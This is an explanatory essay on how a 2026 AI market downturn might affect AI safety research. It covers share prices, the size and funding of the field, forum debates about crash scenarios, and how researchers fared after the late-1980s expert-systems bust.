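# Would an AI downturn scatter AI researchers, and what would that do to safety research?

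## What an AI downturn is and who does safety research

An AI downturn is a sustained fall in AI investment and in hiring by AI companies, whether or not the technology keeps improving. An AI winter is a long downturn in which interest in AI also fades. The best-known one began in the late 1980s, after the boom in expert systems (programs that reasoned from hand-written rules) collapsed.

AI safety research aims to find, measure and reduce the dangers of AI systems, and includes research on how to govern them. Some safety researchers work at the leading labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Others work at nonprofits, universities and government institutes. In a downturn, labs might shrink or close. Their researchers might then disperse, taking jobs at many employers or leaving AI, or they might consolidate, with a few surviving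 companies hiring most of them. Safety research became an organised field after the last AI winter, so no past case shows directly what a downturn would do to it.

### Share prices, investment and technical progress

People discussing an AI crash often conflate a fall in share prices, a fall in investment and hiring, and a slowdown in technical progress. These can cause one another. A company whose share price falls gets less money for each share it sells, a lab with less money buys fewer chips and hires fewer people, and a disappointing model can scare off investors who would have funded the next one. But each of these effects takes time, and any of them may not happen.

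Share prices fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. The Nasdaq Composite, an American index heavy in technology companies, closed at a record on 6 October. On 5 November it fell 5.5%, to nearly 12% below that record, after Democratic gains in the US midterm elections raised the prospect of closer scrutiny of AI and data centres (The Straits Times, 2026, *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq*). On 25 November the narrower Nasdaq-100 was briefly 20% below its own record, and the main index of chip makers was more than 43% below its June high (CNA, 2026, *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74*). Chip stocks lost more than 10% in each of two consecutive months for the first time since 2008 (Ehsan, 2026, *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*). On 4 December they fell another 6.4%, a day after their index had topped 10,000 points (Ehsan, 2026,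 *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%*).

Shares fell even at some companies that were doing good business. Dell, which makes servers for AI, had just raised its annual revenue and profit forecasts for the third time that year, but its shares fell 5.7% on 25 November, according to CNA. Its rival HPE raised its revenue outlook, and its shares fell 16.3%.

The evidence on investment is thinner, and so far it suggests that funding is becoming more expensive but is still available. OpenAI cut the target for its latest fundraising from $30 billion to at most $20 billion, according to Mint's *Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Intel shares tumble up to 14%*. Its annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's target for the quarter. NDTV Profit's *Is AI Boom Hitting A Wall?* cautioned that these are one company's figures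 and do not establish a collapse in demand for AI. The strain is clearer among companies that borrow to build data centres. The yield on bonds from CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing capacity, rose to almost 18%, a sign that lenders see a serious chance of default. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November. They traded 11% below the offer price on 25 November. On 4 December, the day chip shares slumped, they briefly reached their highest level since the debut.

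AI researchers could also lose their jobs during a boom, because companies can cut staff while increasing investment. Jeremy Hsu's *When it all comes crashing down* (2025), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes large technology companies that laid off tens of thousands of workers while spending record sums on chips and data centres. Ron Hetrick, a labour economist at the analytics company Lightcast, suggested that the layoffs were helping to pay for the chips.

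Technical progress continued through the autumn. On 5 November, the day the Nasdaq fell 5.5%, METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mother Jones's *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), METR concluded that AI development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how well the evidence supports the figure.

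Two weeks later, METR published a broader report on publicly available models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It measured each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. On METR's original chart, the time horizon doubled about every four months. The new report added tasks that take people far longer and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

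The gains were clearest on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and models did worse on work that required judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI found faster progress but warned that the measures that had sped up were concentrated in programming and mathematics. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, according to data from inside OpenAI and Google, the tasks AI can manage in real work are much shorter than METR's chart suggests, and their length is growing more slowly.

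OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. On those figures, the agents succeed about half the time on tasks that would take a person roughly three hours. Their success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks had been 23% in March. Neither version of the data shows progress stopping, though Naam may well be right about the level and the pace.

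Something similar happened around 2000, when telecoms companies laid fibre-optic cable in the belief that internet traffic was growing tenfold each year. Several went bankrupt when it turned out to be only doubling, as the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko recounts in Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?*. Doubling every year is still fast growth, and the internet carried on after the bankruptcies. AI may depend more on continued spending, because training a better model takes many chips, which wear out or become outdated within a few years. Transformer expects that a crash would probably delay artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. The delay would begin after investment fell, perhaps a year or more later, and wealthy companies could shorten it by buying computing capacity cheaply.

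Hsu's article presents overrated technology, inadequate revenue and an overheated stock market as parts of one bubble, although they can change separately. A year later, the worry about revenue and debt looks well founded, while the technology has advanced a good deal. If investment falls while models keep improving, safety researchers will have less money, and their work will be needed at least as much. If progress stalls too, their work will be somewhat less urgent.

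One measurable threshold for an AI winter is a drop of at least 50% in annual global AI investment. An AI governance researcher proposed it on a forum in March 2023, reasoning that a winter has to involve a loss of funding as well as excitement, and estimated a 5% chance of one by 2030. That estimate is now dated. OpenAI expected $200 million in revenue that year, and the researcher thought the most likely causes of a winter were technical, such as models that stopped improving with scale or companies that ran out of good training data. Debt and politics have done more than technical problems to drive the 2026 sell-off.

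The threshold is still useful, but it misclassifies some cases. If investment doubled one year and halved the next, the second year would count as a winter, even though labs would be taking in as much as they had before the doubling. A lasting fall of 40% would not count, even though it could put many people out of work. Nobody can apply the threshold to the autumn of 2026 yet, because it requires a year of investment data and only two months of share prices are available.

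### How many safety researchers there are, and who pays them

In the most detailed public count, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese (2025) estimated that AI safety had about 1,100 full-time-equivalent posts (two half-time jobs make one such post) in September 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. Roughly 600 were in technical research, such as testing models for dangerous abilities or studying their inner workings. The other 500 were in governance, policy and advocacy.

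Sorting the active organisations on his technical list by type of employer gives approximately this:

| Employer | Technical posts | Largest entries |
|---|---|---|
| Large AI companies | 90 | Anthropic 40, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 |
| Government bodies | 50 | UK AI Security Institute 50 |
| University groups | 125 | Stanford Center for AI Safety 20, David Krueger's group 15 |
| Nonprofits and small companies | 350 | Apart Research 40, METR 31, Goodfire 29 |

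The labs have an even smaller share of the non-technical posts. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have ten each, compared with 50 at the European AI Office and 40 at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. Across both lists, the three leading labs have about 105 posts, just under a tenth of the total. The largest employer is the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, with 75. On these numbers, cuts at the leading labs would directly threaten only a small part of the field, though some of the nonprofits' donors hold shares in AI companies.

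A tenth is probably too low. McAleese found organisations by searching the web, partly with an AI research tool, and estimated their staff from their websites. This method suits a small nonprofit better than a team inside a company of thousands. Another reader of the count believed that Google DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people. The non-technical list leaves out Anthropic.

Readers also objected more broadly that McAleese's figures cover only people at organisations that present themselves as working on AI safety, while plenty of relevant research happens elsewhere, especially in universities and Chinese institutes. McAleese accepted this. The count omits, for instance, a language model specialist who spends half the week on safety problems. Other errors inflate the count. The technical list has two entries for Apart Research, one with 10 posts and one with 40 (the table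 above uses only the larger). It also includes MATS, which trains new researchers, and Constellation, which runs a shared workspace, and not everyone at either place does research. A staff member at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge thought that perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed posts dealt with the risks of highly advanced AI. The commenter who pressed the objection hardest expected the omissions to outweigh the excess, which seems right given how much relevant academic work is not labelled as safety research.

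The field has grown since. McAleese's fitted curve has technical posts rising by 21% a year, which would bring them close to 800 by the end of 2026. That is an extrapolation, and his previous curve, drawn in 2022, predicted 484 technical posts for 2025, but he found 620. The growth may also have been uneven. METR had about 30 people in spring 2026, according to *How do you measure an AI boom?* in The Indian Express. That is about the same as McAleese's figure from the previous September. At OpenAI, by contrast, the time researchers recorded working on safety and alignment (making AI systems act as their developers intend) rose by 77% between January and September 2026.

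So the labs' share of the field may well be larger now than in 2025. OpenAI attributes its increase partly to new hires and partly to existing researchers who moved from other work. The researchers who moved have other skills, and a company short of money could ask them to go back to building products.

### What would have to survive

Safety research could survive a downturn in some respects and not in others. Researchers might stay in the field, whoever employs them. Work might continue on the same problems with the same methods. And the findings might still change what labs and governments do.

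The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest safety organisations, closed a line of research in 2024 but kept trying to influence decisions. McAleese's technical list gives it ten posts and a closing date of 2024 for its work on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how a reasoning system forms beliefs and pursues goals. The non-technical list includes MIRI as an advocacy group dating from 2024, with five posts. Three other groups on the technical list, with eight posts between them, were still working on agent foundations in 2025. A count of jobs cannot show whether any of MIRI's former researchers hold those posts.

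Safety researchers can also lose influence while keeping their jobs and continuing their work. METR's money comes mainly from private philanthropies, so it might keep its staff and methods through a bad year for the labs. Its assessments of Anthropic, however, depend on what the company lets it see. According to Mother Jones, six METR staff are due to receive access to Anthropic's premises and researchers much like that of employees, and Anthropic decides under its own policy whether such access continues. If Anthropic withdrew it to save money or protect its secrets, METR could still have the same people run the same tests on public models, but it would know far less about what was happening inside the lab.

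## Three views of what a downturn would do to safety research

Most people who have written about this question did so before the 2026 sell-off, in forum posts, newsletters and comments. Some expect safety research to lose its funding and good reputation in a crash. Others expect a crash to weaken AI companies enough for governments to restrain them, or at least to allow some extra time. A smaller group expects the richest companies to hire the people that failing ones let go, so that AI work continues at fewer companies. The autumn of 2026 provides a first, partial test of these predictions.

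### Money, credibility and morale

In 2024, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, made the fullest case that a downturn would hurt safety research. He had in mind the precedent of the 2022 crypto crash, which brought down the exchange FTX. FTX's founder was a major donor to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and supports much AI safety work.

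Todd argued that an AI crash would hit donors first. Many hold AI shares, and their other investments would probably fall at the same time, so their capital might halve. The public would also turn against people who had warned loudly about AI, seeing them as alarmists or as dupes of another bubble. For some years it would be harder to pass new rules because the issue would have lost its urgency. The damage would then compound, because cancelled projects and hostile coverage both hurt morale, and demoralised people quarrel, which attracts more hostile coverage.

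Todd did not think the public would be right to react this way. If AI share prices halved, he might push back his forecast for transformative AI by a couple of years, but he would hardly change his view of how much money safety deserves. He expected funding to tighten less than it did in 2023, after FTX failed. He also thought slower progress would partly offset the harm by leaving more time to prepare. He worried that money and goodwill might disappear even though forecasts had barely changed.

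*The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble*, a forum post from late 2025, is gloomier about reputation. (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude.) The writer accuses companies, especially OpenAI, of using the dangers of AI to advertise its power, and expects talk of danger to look like part of the sales pitch once investors have lost their money. Many funders will then move on, the writer predicts, journalists will lose interest, and safety research will start to put off the bright, technically skilled young people it now attracts. The loss of recruits might do the most lasting harm, because the field depends heavily on new arrivals. Well over half of the 1,100 safety jobs that McAleese counted in 2025 did not exist three years earlier.

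Pessimists disagree about whether funding would dry up. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, posted in December 2025, flatly denies that it would, but says a crash could discredit the claim that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is close. Its writer hopes this will happen and lead to soul-searching in effective altruism. One reader replied that even a 10% chance of transformative AI this decade justifies the present spending on safety. A donor who reasons this way has no reason to stop giving when share prices fall, unless the fall greatly lowers their estimate of that chance. Another reader objected that the 10% figure alone isn't enough to decide the question, because the money could also go towards preventing nuclear war, and because the chance of transformative AI in later decades matters too.

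The prediction about credibility is the easiest to check, and so far it has not come true. In polls that Hashim, Irwin and Ford gathered in September 2026, before the crash, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity" (*Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*, 2026). Some 60% of the electorate thought AI executives were telling the truth about real dangers. The Nasdaq then fell 10% in the week to 20 November, its worst week since March 2020 (NHPR, *The AI boom had a really bad week*, 2026). On 20 November, Hashim, Irwin and Ford wrote that fears of an impending AI catastrophe were higher than ever, largely because of METR's report on Anthropic (*Policy can still work on short timelines*, 2026).

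They were describing people who follow AI policy, and a few weeks is a short time for a reputation to collapse. Still, there is a plausible reason it has held up. When a reader asked why a crash should turn anyone against safety concerns, Todd replied that people who warn of a big risk look as if they cried wolf when it comes to little. He added that the effect of any message is hard to predict. Share prices have slumped in 2026, but models have kept improving, and nobody who warned about powerful AI has been embarrassed by its weakness. Safety researchers would probably lose much more credibility if the technology disappointed people than if investors merely lost money.

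### What a bubble would show about the technology

*The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* treats these two kinds of disappointment as one. Its writer argues that there would certainly be no bubble if language models were a quick path to AGI, so if there is a bubble, they are neither AGI nor any kind of path to it. The post's main consolation, that researchers would have longer to prepare, comes from the same argument.

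The premise supports only a weaker conclusion. If a quick path rules out a bubble, then a bubble would mean the path isn't quick, but there could still be a slow one, with several disappointing years and some bankruptcies along the way.

The post itself also gives reason to doubt the premise. Its writer defines a bubble as a failure by AI companies to earn enough to justify their investments, and accepts that this could happen even if the technology were completely transformative. Models that anyone can download trail the best ones by a few months, perhaps a year, so a rival can buy chips, run a downloaded model and undercut the leaders. The leaders' revenue would suffer however capable their models were, and customers would keep most of the benefit. The premise could still hold if investors saw AGI coming and kept paying until it arrived, but they can misjudge the date, and a lab with heavy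 debts can run out of cash two years before its best model is ready.

A reader's reply in *If an AI financial bubble popped, how much would that change* separates two ways money could be related to AGI. Money is an input, since it buys chips and pays researchers, and a crash takes some of it away whatever the cause. Money might also be an indicator, because investors may have noticed something about the technology. How much a crash indicates about AGI depends on its cause. Export controls on rare earths, trouble at the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC or one struggling company's decision to give up could each burst a bubble without any change in what models can do. The reader also pointed out that anyone who counts a falling market as evidence against AGI should have counted the boom as evidence for it.

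*How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* answers that demand for symmetry with a comparison to chess. A computer that could not play chess competently would clearly be far from general intelligence, yet IBM's Deep Blue could play in 1996 and was nowhere near it. Similarly, investors have been betting on fairly ordinary products like customer service and better office software, and if AI cannot deliver even those, AGI must be a long way off. This is a good argument about a crash caused by useless products, but it has little bearing on one caused by higher interest rates.

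The crash of 2026 looks more like the latter. NHPR attributes it to higher borrowing costs, hostility to data centres in Congress and several state governments, and the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, whom the board has since reinstated. None of these causes concerns what models can do. Croucher (2026), in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, notes that Nvidia had just reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than double that of a year earlier, and reads the sell-off as a judgment on how companies finance AI. Martin, in *Is the AI stock bubble finally bursting?*, observes that the internet also worked and still crashed the markets.

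The financial warning signs in the bubble post still look sound, but the technical ones have held up less well. Croucher cites the European Central Bank's finding that free cash flow, the money left after a company has paid for its operations and investments, turned negative this year at most of the giant American cloud providers. They are borrowing to cover the shortfall. On the technical side, the post's writer thought that the best models were improving only slowly outside coding, and that AGI felt further off than it had in the days of GPT-3.5. Since then, METR has found that development at Anthropic is speeding up, and Anthropic has said that AI now "leads" more than a quarter of its research and development. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Zvi listed new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in *AI #195* and judged that capabilities were advancing "scary fast". The writer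 may have been partly right to treat coding as an exception, since it is still among the areas with the clearest gains.

The list also included the absence of mass unemployment or a sudden economic leap. A commenter replied at the time that if AGI were three to five years away, most of these signs would not appear until near the end of that period. Their absence in 2025 was therefore weak evidence for either side.

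So the writer may well have been right that there was a bubble but wrong about what it implied. This worsens the outlook for safety research in one respect, because a crash that leaves the technology intact gives researchers much less extra time.

### A political opening

In *Preparing for an AI Market Crash*, a series of forum posts, Remmelt (2025) welcomes the prospect of a crash as the best chance to restrict AI, arguing that AI companies have political power while investors believe in them. OpenAI and Anthropic were each losing more than $5 billion a year in early 2025, and Remmelt expected that if one leading company failed, commitments would collapse across the industry. Executives would be distracted and short of money, the press would turn on them, and politicians would stop listening to their lobbyists. For a short time, artists, privacy campaigners, environmentalists, workers, and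 the families of people targeted by deepfakes could act together despite their different complaints about AI. They could win limits on computing power, rules on the use of scraped data, and liability for harmful products.

Others saw the same opportunity. In *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts*, Remmelt asked readers what they would do in a crash. One proposed using the lull in lobbying to secure controls on large models, enforcement before harm occurs, and international treaties. The exchange also covered premarket approval, which would require developers to design a model for specified uses and let independent auditors vet its safety tests.

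Remmelt does not expect safety researchers to lead any of this. In *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* (2025), Remmelt predicts, as Todd does, that a crash would bring ridicule on people who warn of powerful AI. Remmelt also argues that researchers who took jobs in labs and government institutes had bet on AI quickly becoming useful, and that their approach was already failing, since OpenAI had disbanded its superalignment team, which worked on controlling future systems more capable than people. Remmelt thinks the field is also too insular to build coalitions and lacks the training and temperament for civil disobedience, and so proposes funding a movement outside the field. If Remmelt is right, a crash could advance the goal of restraining AI while today's safety researchers lose much of their standing.

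The coalition did appear in 2026, but it came before the crash and helped to cause it. On 4 November, the day before the Nasdaq fell 5.5%, Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged strong AI legislation much more likely. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, reports that voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres. Gage also finds that safety groups and populist opponents of the industry together spent $44.4 million through political committees, compared with $27.9 million from the technology investors and executives who wanted lighter rules.

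How much AI mattered to the result is uncertain. In the exit poll Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but Hashim thinks AI decided few contests beyond some local ones. Either way, campaigners won even though the industry could still afford to fight them. OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman gave $25 million to the other side. If a long downturn ends gifts of that size before the next election, that election will be a proper test of Remmelt's mechanism.

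Passing AI legislation would be harder than the landslide suggests. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. With 56 Democratic senators and about 250 Democrats in the House, that would require 11 Republican senators and about 40 House Republicans. Wiblin thinks modest measures have a better chance, such as protecting whistleblowers at AI companies and requiring reports of serious incidents. Both would give outsiders more information about the labs, which they would need even more if labs in financial trouble began to restrict access.

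A downturn could also make companies behave worse. One of Todd's readers suggested that labs under financial pressure might race harder, because they would no longer feel able to go slowly.

### Recruits and extra time

Another reader of Remmelt's question hoped safety research would gain people. A crash would leave many AI researchers looking for work, and some could move into safety research, depending on the incentives at the time and how well their skills transferred. The field had 600 technical posts in 2025, so a hundred newcomers would increase that number by a sixth. But Todd expects donors to be poorest just when these researchers become available, so the field might have many good applicants but be unable to hire them.

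The governance researcher who proposed the 50% threshold for an AI winter thought mostly about time. *The prospect of an AI winter* says a winter would probably put its writer out of a job, but still calls it "vastly better than some of the alternatives". A winter could therefore be good for safety even if it is bad for safety researchers.

People disagree about how much extra time a crash would give safety researchers. A reader of Todd's post argued that a crash would slow AI much more than the dot-com bust slowed the internet. AI has advanced through exponential growth in computing power and better algorithms, and both depend on rapid growth in investment and in the number of researchers. A crash would interrupt the investment and probably the recruitment too. Yoon, in *2026 Predictions*, forecast that the bubble would pop during 2026 without starting an AI winter, because the pace of data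 centre construction was not the main limit on the most advanced research. Events so far have matched Yoon's forecast, but the market fell only weeks ago and the full effect on construction is not yet clear.

Safety researchers also might not be able to use the time well. A forum writer discussing the possibility of another AI winter pointed out that the leading labs set out to build AGI and would not give up because money was short. AGI might arrive in 2040 instead of 2030, and safety researchers would have less credibility and leverage in the meantime.

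Some safety research might also go out of date. A commenter on *AI Summer Harvest* argues that safety research has mostly failed to carry over from one kind of AI to the next, and that a pause spent studying today's models is of little use if the dangerous ones turn out to be different. A crash could make such a change more likely. Remmelt, who does not welcome every effect of a downturn, expects it to leave a glut of cheap chips for researchers who have lost faith in language models and no longer have managers pressing them for products. They would be free to invent other kinds of AI.

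*Could LLM alignment research reduce x-risk* gives a more hopeful view. ("X-risk" is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster.) Researchers could reuse many of their behavioural tests on a new kind of AI, and could retrain their model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can study the fault. Well-aligned language models could also help to train and oversee whatever came next. Reusing earlier work seems right for tests, which look at what a system does, but is harder to believe for research that traces the inner workings of one particular design.

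### Who would take over the researchers

The prediction of consolidation comes mainly from a commenter on the bubble post, who was arguing about the pace of AI progress and did not discuss safety staff. The commenter wrote that companies such as Google might survive in decent shape even if the bubble burst. They would then have "their pick of the wreckage", meaning failed companies' researchers and half-finished data centres, and could use both to strengthen their own efforts.

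The commenter also estimated that for progress to continue, at least one company would need 2 to 4 gigawatts of computing capacity for training models by 2030, and as much again for running them. Annual revenue of $40 billion to $80 billion should cover that, by the commenter's estimate. OpenAI was then projecting about $20 billion, and the commenter thought $50 billion by 2030 was a very conservative guess for the leading company. OpenAI's annualised revenue had already reached $50 billion by the end of November 2026. Revenue is not profit, but there is clearly enough demand to keep at least one large lab running.

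Replies to Remmelt make the same case by considering what would happen to failing companies. Knight Lee, a forum member, expected companies that wanted an AI team to buy the ones that failed. Microsoft might buy OpenAI, for example. Lee thought that even after bankruptcies, "AI researchers will move elsewhere and continue to have influence", which gives safety advocates a reason to keep working with AI companies. Mitchell Porter added that Google had "oceans of money" and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had rich backers in Microsoft, Amazon and Elon Musk. Vladimir Nesov agreed that the giants would survive, but saw a danger for labs that lost their support. A company can cut research and training at short notice, but a data centre needs years of use to pay for itself, so researchers may lose their jobs long before the data centres close.

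This depends on buyers staying strong while sellers fail. Remmelt thought the failures would happen at the same time, because the industry relies on the same story about future profits. Lee partly conceded the point, estimating a 25% chance of a cascading crash and a 50% chance that spending on AI research would halve at some point before AGI.

The finances of late 2026 give Remmelt's objection more weight. Nearly 29% of AI companies' investment deals are in other AI companies, and more than half of the investment they receive comes from within the sector, according to Bank for International Settlements figures that Martin quotes. The giants have less to spare than Porter assumed, now that most of the big cloud providers invest more cash than they bring in. Nvidia, which has funded several of its own customers, now promises to be "disciplined and selective" about it, as Croucher reports.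 But Anthropic raised $91 billion when it listed its shares, according to The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026). In 2025 a forum reader could imagine Anthropic failing in a downturn, but after that listing it might be one of the buyers instead.

The telecoms bust of the early 2000s is an encouraging precedent for data centres, but it may not apply to people. Croucher notes that demand eventually caught up and the bankrupt companies' networks were put to use. Fibre-optic cables stay in the ground until someone buys them, but researchers can turn down a new owner's offer, or may not get one. A company that buys a failed rival to improve its own models has an obvious use for engineers who know how to train them, but it may already have a safety team or not want one.

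### What the disagreement turns on

Each view assumes something about whether researchers would leave AI if money ran short. Hopes of more recruits for safety depend on many researchers looking for new work, while consolidation depends on most of them staying in the industry. Past downturns can show which is more realistic. Where researchers would go matters just as much. Lee's prediction depends on buyers wanting whole teams and staff being willing to go with them, and recent closures and cuts at AI labs give some idea of how often that happens.

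Todd and *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* make opposite predictions about donor funding in a downturn. This funding matters more to safety researchers than to other AI researchers, because most safety researchers work outside the large companies and could not count on a rich buyer.

The case for consolidation relies on the knowledge a research group holds, but the forum posts contain very little about it. Members learn much of this knowledge by working together and never write it down. It may survive the company's failure if a buyer takes on the whole group. If five employers each take one person, all five researchers may still be doing safety research a year later even though their old line of work has stopped.

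The sharpest disagreement is over how much people outside the labs can influence them. Remmelt thinks outsiders can force the labs to change, and that insiders have mostly wasted their effort. Lee thinks influence will stay with AI researchers wherever they go, and wants safety advocates to keep working with the companies that employ those researchers. If Remmelt is right, safety researchers who lost their jobs at a lab could do as much good at a nonprofit or a campaign group. On Lee's view, they could all find work outside the labs and still have much less effect on how companies build AI.

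## Did researchers leave AI in earlier downturns?

The best evidence comes from the expert-systems bust of the late 1980s. Start-ups broke up and students found it harder to get funding, but most established professors seem to have stayed in AI. Many people who left AI companies went on doing similar work but stopped calling it AI. It is unclear how many left the field altogether, because no study seems to have followed a whole group of researchers through the bust. The evidence is mainly company histories, conference records and the memories of people successful enough to be interviewed.

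### Companies and universities after the bust

In 1984, during the AI boom, a few months' experience in the field was enough to get a well-paid job. That year the Yale professor Drew McDermott warned the main American AI conference that companies and governments might all lose interest within five years, and that researchers would then hurriedly rename their projects. The historian Thomas Haigh quotes this warning in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (2024), a column in Communications of the ACM, and thinks events followed it closely. At the end of 1987, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, abandoned its flagship project to build a self-driving land vehicle. Companies that had bought expert systems, software meant to replace human experts, found they had to hire new experts to maintain them. The computer maker DEC, whose expert systems were the best known in industry, had 59 technical staff maintaining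 them by 1989, which few other companies could afford.

Industry reacted faster than universities. In a later column, *Between the Booms* (2024), Haigh reports that investors stopped funding AI start-ups as their sales slumped. AI groups inside larger companies could no longer rely on the "AI" label to win them money and respect, though some continued under other names. Software that automatically applied a company's rules was called an "expert system" in the 1980s and "business logic" in the 1990s. Haigh has seen no evidence that AI courses disappeared from universities or that established AI faculty moved in large numbers to other parts of computer science.

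That is weaker than evidence that they stayed, since Haigh doesn't count faculty. But it is plausible, because a tenured professor could keep a job and go on teaching AI without a grant. Students and postdocs didn't have that protection, and Haigh thinks the shortage of grants reduced their opportunities. AI may therefore have lost more people because they never entered the field than because they left it. Records of people leaving AI would not include a student who would have written an AI thesis in 1985 but chose databases in 1991.

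The damage also varied from place to place. When Haigh studied computer science at Manchester in the early 1990s, the university still had four AI faculty, a group of postdocs and funded doctoral students. It had never received the giant grants that went to the elite labs. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

The longest run of figures is for combined attendance at AI conferences. Attendance peaked in 1986, fell until about 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s. Someone who finished a doctorate in 1986 would have been in their fifties by then.

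These attendance figures show that interest in AI was low for a long time, but they don't show how many researchers left the field. By the mid-1980s the main American conference had begun to feel like a trade show, so many of the people who stopped coming had probably been there to sell software or consider buying it. A professor whose grant ran out might have skipped the conference but kept working. Attendance can also recover after the original researchers have left, if enough new ones arrive. In addition, two general conferences dominated the field in the 1980s, but by the early 2010s researchers were spread across about a dozen, on subjects such as robotics and computer vision.

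### What happened to the start-ups and their staff

None of the four best-known expert-systems companies exists today, as Senator (2026) points out in *Implications for AI Research*, but all four outlasted the bust by about a decade or more. In *If It Works, It's Not AI*, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) thesis, Phillips (1999) recorded what they were selling by then.

| Company | Business in 1999 | How it ended, according to Senator |
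|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Group | Consulting on call centres and decision support | The British firm Logica bought it in 1998 |
| Inference | Software for online customer service | Another company acquired it in 1999 |
| IntelliCorp | Software for managing business processes | It sold its assets to Tricentis in 2019 |
| Teknowledge | Software for sharing knowledge across networks | It stopped operating between 2007 and 2010 |

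Of the 13 AI companies that Phillips profiled, ten still existed in some form in 1999, some only as part of a company that had bought them. But a company could survive without most of its staff. Gold Hill, which made tools for Lisp, the main AI programming language, had 85 employees at its peak. By March 1990 it had 21, and it then laid off 11 more. A few of the remaining employees bought the business and made it profitable, so it counts as a survivor despite losing nearly nine in ten of its jobs. Lucid, another Lisp company, also counts, although it failed in the 1990s. A British firm bought most of the rights to its Lisp products and hired three or four key people.

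Some companies cut staff while they still had plenty of money. Teknowledge shed 60 of its 200 employees when it had $34 million in working capital and no debt, according to the trade publication Tech Monitor. Symbolics, which built computers specially for AI programs, laid off 160 people, 17% of its workforce. Tech Monitor listed the company's vice-president for engineering among them.

Nobody seems to have traced where most of these people went, but a few cases suggest that the timing of their job losses mattered. Lucid began after Symbolics laid off a group of programmers in 1983. Investors were keen on AI then, so the programmers could start a company and continue much the same work. Staff who left Teknowledge in 1987 were less lucky. In the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018), the transcript of a meeting of expert-systems pioneers, Denny Brown recalled that Teknowledge fired the head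 of its custom software group, who then founded Coherent Thought. Brown resigned to join him. Teknowledge sued, which made the new company less valuable to investors. Coherent Thought was seeking a second round of funding in 1990 when Iraq invaded Kuwait. Venture capital dried up, and the company's investors closed it.

An AI company could also grow during the winter, as Carnegie Group did. In 1992 it lost its defence business, which had brought in 40% of its revenue, and laid off a fifth of its staff. According to Phillips, it had 175 employees that year and 300 when Logica bought it six years later. Logica announced a price of $35 million, but Mark Fox, one of the founders, recalled about $15 million at the museum's meeting twenty years after the sale. Memories recorded that late should be treated with some caution.

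After the 1980s bust, the buyers of AI companies mostly came from outside AI, unlike in the commenter's scenario, where Google takes what it wants from failed AI companies. One buyer, Logica, sold software and services. Another, the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, paid about $10 million in 1991 for Advanced Decision Systems, a defence research company. Brian McCune, one of its founders, thought it would have sold for twice as much in 1989. AI had not yet made any company rich enough to hire everyone.

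Other people took AI methods into businesses that didn't call themselves AI. Sanjiv Sidhu, who had worked in Texas Instruments' AI laboratory, founded i2 in 1988 to sell software for planning factory production. It had revenues of $362 million in 1998. Phillips found that most financiers avoided "artificial intelligence" companies in the early 1990s, so firms described the customer's problem instead. According to Senator, researchers also applied for grants to work on "decision support" or "machine intelligence". Counting AI jobs by title would have shown many departures by people whose work had hardly changed.

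Some jobs also moved to the start-ups' customers. Peter Friedland, a founder of IntelliCorp, recalled that companies often built their own groups once expert systems became important to them. The field therefore lost fewer jobs than the start-ups did, at least until their customers also lost interest.

### How Cyc stayed together

Doug Lenat kept leading Cyc, the most ambitious AI project of the 1980s, and it continued the same line of work. He set out to give computers common sense by writing down millions of things that everybody knows, such as that people sleep lying down. He ran the project at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas, that about 20 American companies funded because they feared Japanese competition. By the mid-1990s the companies were less afraid of Japan, and their funding was shrinking.

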